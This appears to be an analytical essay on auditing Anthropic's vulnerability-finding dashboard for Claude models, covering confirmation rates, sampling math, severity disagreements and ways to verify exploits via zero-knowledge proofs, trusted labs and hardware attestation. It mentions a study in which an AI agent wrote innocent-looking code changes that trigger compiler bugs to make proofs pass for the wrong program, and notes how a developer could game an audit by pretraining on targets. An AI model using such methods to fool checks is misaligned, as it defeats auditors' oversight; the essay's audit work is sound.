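On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. A matching hash supports only one report at a time, so it doesn't show whether totals like these are right. An auditor has to find out what each figure measures and then examine a sample of the underlying findings.

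### The stages of the dashboard

The models first produce candidates, which are suspected flaws that no human has checked. One of six outside firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

The table compares the latest dashboard with the first one, using the May totals in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* and in Garrity's June analysis.

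| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws, before any triage |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | A firm has judged whether the finding is real |
| Confirmed | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | The firm judged it real |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | The maintainer has a checked report |
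| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | The maintainer has an unchecked report |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | The sum of the two rows above |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Anthropic knows of a fix released after the report |

The November reports went to 680 projects, up from 281 in May. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects when 281 had received reports, but Help Net Security gives 281 as the number scanned.

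About 63% of the November reports went out without the outside check, so the 94.2% figure doesn't apply to them, and Anthropic labels them as possibly containing false positives. Firms also confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic reported after review. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed, but some of the unreported findings may be flaws that were already known, and the dashboard doesn't show how many fall into each group.

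The totals cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models together. Anyone using them as evidence about Mythos Preview, the withheld model, needs the same table for that model alone.

### What counts as a true positive

A finding is a true positive if the firm decides that the flaw is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because users can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic has a fair reason for counting such flaws, since the firm decides before the maintainer has seen the report. Anthropic also warns that the firms can make mistakes, and calls the rate only one proxy for impact.

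The rate therefore measures how often the flaws the model reports are real, not how many new flaws it finds. If three runs of the model each report the library's forgotten check in different words, a firm could confirm all three reports, giving a rate of 100% for a single flaw. Anthropic tries to count each candidate once, but it found in November that duplicates get through.

The definition also leaves open how much a flaw must matter. Anthropic describes the firms as confirming a "real bug" in one sentence and a "real vulnerability" in another. For curl, that difference decided almost everything. In late October the project joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software, and on 5 November it received reports of 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, the lead developer, describes what the maintainers made of them in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

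- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability in the maintainers' judgement. Either figure could appear on a dashboard as the share of findings that were "real". The 11% figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg doesn't know which model Anthropic used. The same scanner had earlier found a high-severity flaw that he ranks among the worst in curl for a long time, so a search with a low confirmation rate can still find serious flaws.

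In the May scan of curl, the model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The curl team spent some hours reviewing them and concluded that one was a real vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. In both scans, the model was good at noticing mistakes in the code but poor at judging whether they affected security, a weakness that Stenberg says human reporters share.

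### Why the 94.2% covers only the reviewed findings

The firms reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, so it isn't valid to apply the 94.2% rate from that sample to the full set and estimate about 35,800 real flaws. Based on the published totals alone, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 15.8%, if the other 31,590 are all false, to 99.0%, if they are all real.

The 94.2% may not be a good estimate for the unreviewed findings, because Anthropic says that it prioritises critical and high-severity ones for review rather than picking at random. In May, findings that the model rated high or critical made up 27% of the candidates (6,202 of 23,019) but roughly 92% of the reviewed ones (1,752 of about 1,900). Only about 1% of the candidates rated medium or low had been reviewed. Echo, a software supply chain company, thought that May's 90.8% might describe little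 more than the best candidates, according to Help Net Security.

That is plausible, though the bias could run the other way. Claims of critical flaws are bolder than claims of minor ones and may be wrong more often. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger without knowing how the company ordered the queue.

Anthropic made a more careful extrapolation in May. Of the findings reviewed by then, 62.4% had proved both real and high or critical in severity. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, which gave nearly 3,900. The reviewed findings came from that same group, but the estimate still assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed ones resembled them. If the firms received the most convincing reports first, 3,900 is too high.

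The rise from 90.8% to 94.2% is hard to interpret for the same reason. If Anthropic left the earlier verdicts unchanged, the firms confirmed 4,283 of the 4,476 findings they reviewed after May, or 95.7%. The models may have improved, or Anthropic may have become better at choosing which findings to send for review.

### A random sample drawn by the auditor

An auditor can replace the guesswork with a modest random sample:

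1. Anthropic freezes the complete list of candidates, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and gives the auditor a hash of the list. The public ledger won't do, because it leaves out most candidates.
2. The auditor divides the list into groups, or strata, by the model's severity rating.
3. The auditor draws findings from each stratum, using a random number that nobody could have predicted when Anthropic froze the list, such as the result of a later public lottery.
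4. Reviewers whom the auditor appoints try to reproduce each finding in the version of the code that the model examined. They don't see the model's rating or any earlier verdict.
5. They record each finding as a new vulnerability, a known or duplicate one, a bug without security consequences, a false report, or undecided.

Reviewers must not replace a difficult finding with an easier one, because that would reintroduce the bias the sample is meant to remove. If another run of the model discards weak reports before the sample is drawn, as happened in April, the sample measures the model and its filter together.

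For a simple random sample of *n* findings, of which a share *p* turns out to be real, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 300 findings and a rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/300) = 0.034, or about ±3.4 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many findings. The margin is almost the same whether the full list has 5,000 candidates or 37,966.

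In a stratified sample, the auditor has to weight each stratum by its share of the full list. If stratum *h* holds a share *W* of all candidates, and *p* of the *n* findings sampled from it are real, then:

- overall rate = sum of *W* × *p* over the strata
- margin = 1.96 × √(sum of *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the strata)

In the May proportions, 26.9% of candidates were rated high or critical and 73.1% were rated lower. If an auditor reviewed 150 from each group and found, in this invented example, that 90% of the first sample and 60% of the second were real, the overall rate would be 0.269 × 0.90 + 0.731 × 0.60 = 68%, with a margin of ±5.9 points. Pooling the 300 findings without weights would wrongly give 75%, because it treats the two groups as equally large. An auditor who reviewed only the first group would report 90%.

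The margin is wider than 3.4 points mainly because the larger group has only 150 findings in the sample and its rate is closer to one half. An auditor who mostly cares about the overall rate should sample more findings from that group. An auditor who wants a separate rate for critical findings, accurate to about 3.4 points, needs to sample around 300 critical findings.

A sample of 300 findings is feasible, since it is under 5% of the number the firms have already reviewed. The auditor could reduce the work further by drawing mainly from the unreviewed candidates and rechecking perhaps 50 of the firms' verdicts. If the recheck confirms all 50, the firms' error rate is probably below about 6%. Before drawing the sample, the parties should agree on who will report any newly confirmed flaws to maintainers.

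### Comparing severity ratings

Five published comparisons of the model's severity ratings give very different impressions. The 98% figure for April comes from WaveSpeedAI's summary of the technical post by Carlini and colleagues.

| Comparison | Who gave the second rating | Findings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Contractors | 198 reports | 89% identical, 98% within one level |
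| Anthropic, May | Outside firms, in a few cases Anthropic | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | 62.4% real and high or critical |
| Echo, on the May data | Maintainers and independent scorers | 27 with CVE numbers | 13 identical (48%) |
| VulnCheck, September | Maintainers | Ledger findings with both ratings | Model: 91.5% high or critical; maintainers: 51.3% |
| Anthropic, November | Outside firms | 1,868 on the ledger | 88.0% identical, 97.9% within one level |

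Some of the difference comes from what counts as success. If the model rates a flaw critical and the firm rates it high, that counts as a disagreement under the April method but a success under the May method. The May figure also counts false reports as failures. The firms rated 69% of the real flaws (1,094 of 1,587) high or critical.

In November's data the equivalent figure is 96%. The model gave 1,430 findings one of its top two ratings, and the firms also put 1,373 of those in the top two. The model may have become better at rating, but the selection of findings may also have raised the figure. Anthropic compares ratings only for the findings on its ledger, which holds 1,868 of the 6,009 that firms have confirmed, and it prioritises severe flaws when it reports. A finding that a firm downgraded from high to low is therefore less likely to have reached the ledger, so the comparison may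 leave out many of the disagreements. An auditor can test this by comparing the model's and the firms' ratings for all 6,009.

The firms agreed with only 170 of the model's 302 critical ratings (56%) and lowered most of the others to high. The overall figure of 88% is better because both sides rated most findings high. A person who rated every finding "high" without reading it would have matched the firms 65% of the time.

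Maintainers tend to rate flaws as less severe than the security firms do. The gap in Garrity's comparison means that maintainers moved at least 40% of the findings out of the top two severity levels. In one of Echo's cases, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates other software, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would first need control of an area of the system that already held a privileged internal credential. In another case, the model rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, a security firm rated it high, and the maintainers rated it medium. Echo found mismatches in 14 ratings, and the model had overstated the severity in 13 of them.

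Anthropic says that Claude rates a flaw before any maintainer has commented and without each project's own rules for severity. The two cases fit that explanation. Maintainers also have an interest in the rating, since a lower one makes a flaw less urgent and less embarrassing. Garrity also objects that the ledger omits the CVSS metrics, the standard answers about access, effort and damage used to calculate a severity score. With those answers, a reader could see whether the model's and the maintainer's ratings differed over the flaw itself or over how people use the software.

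To check the capability claim, the auditor should have independent reviewers score the sampled findings using published metrics. The maintainers' ratings are more relevant to the benefit claim because they reflect the danger to actual users.

### Recounting the ledger

Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, and his articles end with an invitation to buy it. But he counted entries in a public ledger, so anyone can repeat his work. In September he reported several mismatches:

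- The dashboard gave 421 patched findings, while the ledger marked 202 as fixed.
- The separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, while the main ledger contained 82.
- The list of GitHub security advisories had 49 entries, while the main ledger contained 77.
- Maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them.

The first gap could be an innocent result of timing. If findings are marked as fixed in the ledger only after their disclosure windows close, recent patches would appear in the total before they appear in the ledger. An auditor can check this by asking for the 421 identifiers. The 18 early patches matter because Anthropic defines a patched finding as one whose patch came after the report. If the total includes any of them, Anthropic gets credit for repairs that maintainers made without its help.

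Garrity also doubted the true positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is weak because Anthropic withdraws an entry when it edits a report, and a real flaw can wait months for a patch. Garrity also writes that 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, but the 2,298 entries he lists as reported or fixed are 8.8% of 26,153.

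Some of the problems he found are gone. In June he noticed that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased in April, but the November dashboard includes it. Other counts remain hard to use. Anthropic says its findings have received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. The November page lists only 95 of the CVE records, and the company says the rest are unpublished or concern findings still in their disclosure window. Those 95 records cover 91 findings, because four findings have two records each. Three advisories for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, all point to the same three findings. An auditor should therefore count distinct flaws rather than identifiers.

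In November Anthropic corrected its totals, explaining in its notes that many reported findings duplicated its other findings and that it had stopped counting these, along with some withdrawn ones. The correction lowered the counts of all reports, direct reports and acknowledged reports from their October levels. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but didn't state how many findings it removed. The drop in the total since October understates the removals, because Anthropic also sent new reports during the month. The note doesn't cover confirmed findings either, so an auditor should ask whether those 6,009 still include duplicates.

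### The small number of patches

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 8 June 2026), Schneier objected to the May figures. Anthropic was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, yet almost none had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called the company's refusal to release details a big problem. He also flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know that without the data he was asking for.

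Anthropic had already given its reasons: the 90-day window had only begun, maintainers were overloaded, and some fixes appear without an announcement.

By November, the first reason was weaker, because all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May had passed their 90th day by 20 August. On 2 November Anthropic knew of 629 patches, including those for later reports. Even if all 629 were for reports sent by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports. At least 60% therefore had no known patch after more than five months, unless many were among the duplicates that Anthropic later removed.

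The remainder could be due to overload, unannounced fixes, or many reports of real but trivial bugs, like the 36 that curl received. Schneier's suspicion was reasonable because the dashboard can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for the benefit claim. An auditor could pick 100 of the old unpatched reports at random, ask the maintainers about them, and check the code.

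### What the counts leave out

The dashboard has no figure for the flaws that the models missed. Later in May, after the scan of curl that found a single vulnerability, Stenberg wrote in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release. The release eventually fixed 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. A clean scan by Mythos Preview therefore doesn't prove that a program is safe, although it isn't a fair comparison to set one scan against several weeks of work by many researchers.

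An auditor can estimate how many flaws a search missed by comparing it with a second, independent search. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the total is roughly *a* × *b*/*c*. Suppose the model finds 40 flaws, a human team finds 30, and 12 are the same. The estimate is 40 × 30/12 = 100, so the model found about 40% of them. The true total is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap larger than chance would produce.

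The published counts also omit failed runs, so readers can't tell whether 37,966 candidates came from 50,000 runs or five million. The model would be far less impressive in the second case. Tenable, a security company that tested the model for Project Glasswing, reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that repeated runs of the same prompt produced different numbers of issues and different severity rankings. An auditor should therefore repeat a scan several times and publish the range of results.

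Nobody can calculate the cost per finding without knowing the number of runs. Help Net Security reports that finding an actionable vulnerability still costs a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be severe. The figure depends heavily on which costs and findings are counted. Suppose hypothetically that a scan costs $50,000 and produces 100 candidates, each costing another $500 to review. Reviewers confirm 90, of which 30 are new and serious. Dividing the scanning cost by all the confirmed findings gives $556 each. Dividing the full $100,000 by the new and serious findings gives $3,333 each, which is the figure a defender with a limited budget needs.

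The dashboard covers only open-source software, so it does not include Anthropic's largest claim. In a May post, Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own products. It gave the example of Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic attributes the ten thousand to both itself and its partners. If that total includes the 6,202 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, the partners' share could be below 4,000.

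The partners don't have to list their findings on the ledger, and each company may count and rate flaws differently. But like Mozilla, the partners mostly have to fix what they report, so their results may well be more reliable than the open-source totals. To use these results as evidence, an auditor would need each partner's numbers for the same stages, from candidates to patches, and permission to sample its private list.

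## Proving an exploit works without showing it

A hash commitment ties a developer to a file, but the file may hold an exploit that never worked. Another organisation could run the exploit to check, but it would then know how to attack the software. People who report vulnerabilities for a reward have the same problem. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes how they often film the exploit doing something that should be impossible, such as opening the calculator on the victim's computer, but such a film is easy to fake.

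A zero-knowledge proof is much harder to fake. It convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For an exploit, the statement is:

*I know an input w such that program P, run on w, reaches a forbidden state.*

Everybody knows *P*, but only the prover knows *w*, the exploit. The forbidden state is anything the software should never do, such as giving an ordinary visitor the rights of staff. A good proof system has three properties:

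- **Completeness:** a prover who has a working exploit can always convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** a prover who has none cannot, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

The developer needs zero knowledge because a proof that leaked *w* would reveal the exploit, while the auditor needs soundness, which the security firm OtterSec (2026) calls the critical property.

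### How a program becomes equations

Suppose the library software stores a reader's nickname in four memory cells. The fifth cell records whether the reader is staff, with 0 meaning no. The program should refuse nicknames longer than four characters, but the programmer mistyped the limit as five. If a nickname has five characters, the program writes the fifth into the staff cell.

Let *n* be the length of the nickname, *x* the code of its fifth character and *f* the final content of the staff cell. With two helper values, *s* and *v*, the prover has to know numbers that satisfy four equations:

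1. *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) = 0
2. 120*s* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)
3. *f* = *s* × *x*
4. *f* × *v* = 1

The first equation holds only for the lengths the faulty check accepts, 0 to 5. The second makes *s* equal to 1 if the nickname has five characters and 0 if it is shorter. The third copies the fifth character, if there is one, into the staff cell. The fourth has a solution only if the staff cell is not zero, because nothing multiplied by zero gives 1.

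Proof systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. With the small prime 101, a five-character nickname whose last character has the code 7 gives *n* = 5, *s* = 1, *x* = 7, *f* = 7 and *v* = 29. The value of *v* is 29 because 7 × 29 = 203, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101.

If the programmer corrects the limit, the factor (*n* − 5) disappears from the first equation. Then *s* and *f* have to be 0, the fourth equation has no solution, and nobody can prove the statement about the repaired program.

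Anyone can solve these four equations, so hiding the answer would be pointless. Real software can lead to billions of equations, and solving them is as hard as finding the exploit. Engineers therefore don't write equations for each program. They write them once for a processor and repeat them for every step the program takes. In the method that Green and colleagues use, the prover runs the program on the exploit, records every step, and proves three things about the record:

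- Each step follows from the one before it by the rules of the processor.
- Whenever the program reads a memory cell, it gets the value last written there.
- The first two checks concern the same reads and writes, so the prover can't combine the steps of one run with the memory of another.

A last condition requires the forbidden state to occur somewhere in the record.

The verifier can check the record without reading it. In many newer systems, the prover encodes the record in polynomials, which are formulas such as 3*z*² + 2*z* + 1, and commits to them. If the record breaks a rule anywhere, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at most at one million points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a false record has less than a one in 10³² chance of passing. The prover mixes in random terms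 so that the values she discloses at that point reveal nothing about the exploit.

### The first proofs for real software

In *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), the security company Trail of Bits announced a four-year project with the cryptographer Matthew Green to build software for such proofs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the project through its SIEVE programme. The project produced Green and colleagues' system. The other main system, presented in Cuéllar and colleagues' *Cheesecloth* (2023), also has links to SIEVE.

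Cheesecloth translates a program's source code into instructions for a simple, invented processor. The equations used in the proof include a general check for memory errors, so the prover doesn't have to say where in the program the error occurs. In one test, the prover showed the verifier that a secret picture file triggered a memory error in GRIT, an image converter, within about 6,000 steps, without revealing the picture or the faulty line.

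The hardest test used Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A visitor could send a short message, claim it was long, and get back other data from the server's memory. Because a leak like this cannot be identified by checking memory for a single forbidden value, Cuéllar and colleagues labelled each piece of secret data with the connection it belonged to, then proved that one user's password reached another user's connection. The verifier did not learn what type of message the flaw involved.

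Green and colleagues work with the compiled program instead of its source code, so the proof applies to the file that the device runs and the prover doesn't need the source. Their targets run on the MSP430, a small processor for low-power devices, and come from a set of hacking puzzles about a smart lock. In each puzzle, the program reaches the forbidden state when it calls the function that opens the lock.

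| System and target | Steps | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheesecloth, GRIT | about 5,000 | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| Cheesecloth, FFmpeg (video software) | 79,000 | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| Cheesecloth, OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |
| Green and colleagues, an easy lock | 2,392 | 22 s | 295 MB |
| Green and colleagues, the longest reported run | 50,823 | 7 min 34 s | 6 GB |

The OpenSSL figures are uncertain, because Cuéllar and colleagues give about 37 hours and 460 GB elsewhere in the same paper. The prover and the verifier had to stay online and exchange messages throughout. Such an exchange convinces only the verifier who took part, so it would suit an auditor better than the public. Green and colleagues instead produce a file that anyone can check later.

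### What proofs can do in 2026

Since then, zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) have made such proofs much easier to produce. A zkVM can prove that almost any program written in an ordinary language, usually Rust, ran correctly. SP1, from the company Succinct, is a popular zkVM.

*PP-Mark* (2026) gives a rough idea of the speed, though it proved facts about watermarks in AI-generated content, not exploits. An older version of SP1 took 49 seconds and produced a 41 MB proof. The paper projects 17 seconds for a newer version with improved code, which produces a 2.8 MB proof. Groth16, another type of proof, took 438 seconds but shrank the result to 1,499 bytes.

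The slower figure, seven minutes, is the one that applies to an exploit. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) points out that SP1's own proofs are not zero-knowledge, even though SP1 is called a zero-knowledge virtual machine. They could leak information about the secret input, so the prover has to wrap them in a Groth16 proof. Seven minutes is still a short time, and a 1,499-byte proof is small enough to print in an announcement.

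Smart contracts suit these methods particularly well because the rules of the blockchain are exact and the forbidden state, a loss of funds, is easy to define. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a prover could publish only the state of a blockchain before and after an attack and hide the transactions in between.

Exploits against browsers and operating systems remain difficult to prove. At the speed Green and colleagues reported, proving a billion instructions would take 54 days and produce 119 terabytes of data. Newer systems are far faster, but a zkVM runs one program with no operating system beneath it, so proving an attack on the Linux kernel would require simulating a whole computer inside the zkVM. This makes it impractical to prove exploits for many of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous.

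### Google's secret circuits

The best test of the idea so far came in March 2026, when Google's researchers said they had found ways for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography using fewer computing resources. This cryptography protects Bitcoin and much else. The researchers kept the designs, called circuits, secret and published zero-knowledge proofs instead. Babbush and Neven (2026) explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that publishing the circuits could help attackers, but an unsupported warning could also damage confidence in a currency. A developer faces much the same choice when it announces a dangerous model but withholds the model's findings.

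Google's proof covered a run of a simulator that read a secret circuit, tried it on 9,024 random inputs, and counted the operations and qubits (the quantum computer's units of memory). On 17 April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of an even better circuit, and Google's verification code accepted it even though no such circuit existed. The simulator didn't check whether the operations in the secret input were valid, so an invalid code could make it perform a resource-intensive operation without counting it. The forged proof reported none of these operations, but the circuit behind it used almost six million.

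The cryptography worked as intended, but the proof established only that some input made Google's program output those numbers. Google fixed the program, and the flaws did not affect its scientific claims. Before accepting such a proof, an auditor has to examine the program that defines success and ideally pay someone to attempt a forgery. Trail of Bits could find the flaws only because Google had published its code.

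The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), one of the researchers behind the proofs, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, had published circuits with similar resource requirements, using Google's own earlier papers. Gidney no longer recommends the method, writing that "the benefits are negligible, and the costs are many". He argues that a proof draws attention to the problem, reveals to rivals that a solution exists, and lets criminals identify whom to threaten for it.

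That judgement is too harsh for software flaws. A new cryptographic standard takes years to introduce, but a patch can take days, and the exploit has to stay secret only until the patch is released. But his second objection still applies, because a public proof that some small library has a memory error would show attackers where to look, just as an early notice can. So the developer should give the proof to the auditor and the maintainer first, and publish it after the patch.

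### Other ways a valid proof can mislead

Green and colleagues warn that a valid proof can be meaningless if the statement it proves is badly chosen. For example, a prover might show that the library program crashes on some input. If the program is supposed to stop when it receives invalid input, that crash is not a flaw, even though the proof is valid.

As a defence, many systems place programs at unpredictable positions in memory, so an exploit may work only once in a thousand attempts. If the prover chooses the random numbers that set these positions, she can retry in private until the exploit succeeds, and then prove only that run. The auditor should therefore choose the random numbers, after the prover has committed to the exploit.

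The compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, also needs scrutiny. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) tested 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 produced wrong results on SP1. The bugs hardly ever affected existing programs by accident. But an AI agent, at about $40 per project, wrote innocent-looking changes that triggered a known bug in 11 of 20 projects. An auditor should therefore compile the program herself, using a compiler that has the latest fixes.

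The proof also applies only to the version of the program that SP1 runs, which is compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few ordinary computers use. A memory error that gives an attacker control in that version may only cause a crash in the version people have installed, because the two arrange memory differently. Green and colleagues avoid this problem by using the device's own program file, but only for a very small device.

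Proof systems have flaws too. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) found 11 bugs in three of the six zkVMs they tested with their tool *Arguzz*, and *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 14 that were previously unknown and have since been repaired. In September 2026 the payment project Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. According to Tan and colleagues, Payy's own equations were correct and the error was in the underlying proof system. Repeating a proof on a second zkVM protects against some such errors, but less against compiler bugs, since the same 15 Rust compiler bugs affected both zkVMs that Tan and colleagues tested.

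### What a proof gives away or leaves out

The statement usually names the program and reveals roughly how long the exploit runs. A prover could hide the target by proving only that some program on a public list is flawed. Cuéllar and colleagues mention an earlier system that can do this for code snippets of up to 50 lines, but hiding a large program among many others would take much more computation.

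Logic flaws are harder than memory errors to describe without giving them away, because one rule against writing outside assigned memory fits every program, while a logic flaw breaks a rule specific to its program. For the forgotten check in the library software, the prover would have to state that readers may see only their own loans, and anyone who reads that rule knows what to try. Cheesecloth's labels would help a little, because the prover could mark every reader's records as private and prove only that some record reached the wrong person. Even then, someone would have to add exceptions for librarians, who may see everything.

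The equations describe only the results a processor should compute, so they don't cover attacks like Spectre and Meltdown, which exploited side effects of how the processor does its work. Green and colleagues therefore exclude attacks of this kind.

The proof does not show where the exploit came from, which is its most important omission for an audit. A person, an older model or a criminal seller could have supplied *w*, and the proof would look the same. It also leaves out failed attempts, so a hundred valid proofs would not establish how often the model succeeds.

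### Running the exploit in a trusted laboratory

A laboratory that both sides trust can answer the same question with much less mathematics:

1. The laboratory downloads the software from the maintainer and installs it on a clean computer with no network connection.
2. It places a long random number in a file that the exploit should not be able to read.
3. The developer brings the exploit on an encrypted drive, and the laboratory checks its hash against the published commitment.
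4. The laboratory runs the exploit and compares its output with the random number.
5. It repeats the test with new random numbers and restarts the computer each time, so that memory is arranged differently.
6. If the maintainer has a private patch, the laboratory runs the exploit on the patched version, where it should fail.
7. It erases the computer and publishes the number of attempts and successes.

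With a 128-bit random number, the developer has no realistic chance of guessing the answer. The test works for flaws in browsers, kernels and even processors, and a competent team could probably do it in a day. The developer's staff can run the exploit so that the laboratory doesn't have to read it, although a determined technician could still make a copy.

The public has to believe the laboratory, so it should be as independent as the auditor. Two laboratories that reach the same result separately are more convincing than one. This is the best method for most audits, because the auditor already has to be someone the public and the developer trust with secrets.

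### Letting the hardware sign the result

If the two sides cannot agree on people to trust, they may be able to agree on a chip. A trusted execution environment is protected hardware that runs a program in isolation, so that even the owner of the computer should be unable to read its memory or change what it does. Through remote attestation, the chip can sign a statement of which program ran. For an exploit, it could work like this:

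1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program and compute its hash.
3. The chip loads the program into protected memory and hashes it.
4. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The auditor sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the program's hash, the random number and the program's public key.
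6. The developer and the auditor check the signature, the manufacturer's certificate, the hash and whether the chip has its security updates.
7. The developer encrypts the exploit with the program's public key, so only that program can open it.
8. The program runs the exploit against the target, erases it, and has the chip sign the result.

The design of the test program matters as much as it did for Google's simulator. An exploit that takes over an operating system might also take over anything running beside it, including the code that checks whether the exploit worked. That code and the target should therefore run in separate protected areas.

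Attestation also depends on the manufacturer and on the chip's resistance to attack. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted signing keys from Intel's protected hardware by exploiting a flaw related to Meltdown. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory, and recovered keys that made it possible to forge attestations. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks.

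That exclusion is awkward for audits, because the party with a motive to cheat usually owns the computer. The risk to cloud customers from a dishonest technician is small, but an AI developer could keep a machine that forges attestations in its own building for years. The parties should put the computer in a neutral data centre and let both sides inspect it and watch the room.

Genuine signatures don't stop a developer from showing only its best runs, so the parties should agree on the number of runs in advance and include a run number in each signed report.

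### Tying a result to the withheld model

Attestation can provide evidence that a particular model produced an exploit, which a proof of the exploit does not. A model's parameters, or weights, form a file that can be hashed like any other. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, proposes running safety tests of AI models inside trusted execution environments, so that an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The demonstration used Llama 3.1, whose weights are public.

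For a withheld cyber model, the developer would first publish a hash of the weights. Then the auditor would choose the software to attack. The protected computer would hash the weights as it loaded them, run the search and test any exploit it found. Its signed report would list the hashes of the weights, the instructions, the tools and the target software, as well as the number of attempts and the result. With the instructions on record, the auditor could rule out that someone had given the model the answer.

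The order matters because a developer who knew the target in advance could train the model on the solution. The weights would then contain the exploit, and the hash and the signature would still be correct.

A matching hash also doesn't show that partners use the tested model. The computers that serve the model to partners would have to attest the same hash, but developers often convert a model to a more compact format for daily use, which changes the hash. The auditor could ask the developer to do the conversion inside protected hardware, with a signed report linking the old hash to the new one. Otherwise, the auditor has to fall back on comparing the two models' answers.

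Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the chip. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, describes how a developer can commit to a model and its training data, then prove the answer to an auditor's question about them. Its examples are recommendation systems and image classifiers. For language models, *zkLLM* (2024), by Sun, Li and Zhang, reports proving one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A search for vulnerabilities takes a huge number of such calculations, probably with a much larger model. Attestation slows a model down far less, so it is the realistic choice for now, despite the weaknesses of the hardware.

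### An older answer from arms control

Weapons inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before a country dismantles it, but the country won't let them learn the design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. Like a trusted execution environment, it works only if both sides trust it.

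Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a different solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The inspectors shine neutrons through the object and count how many arrive at each detector. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a real warhead would bring every total to the same number, say 1,000. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point, the host preloads 700 there. Because a real warhead gives 1,000 at every detector, apart from random variation, the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. If a fake lets 500 through at the same point, the total is 1,200.

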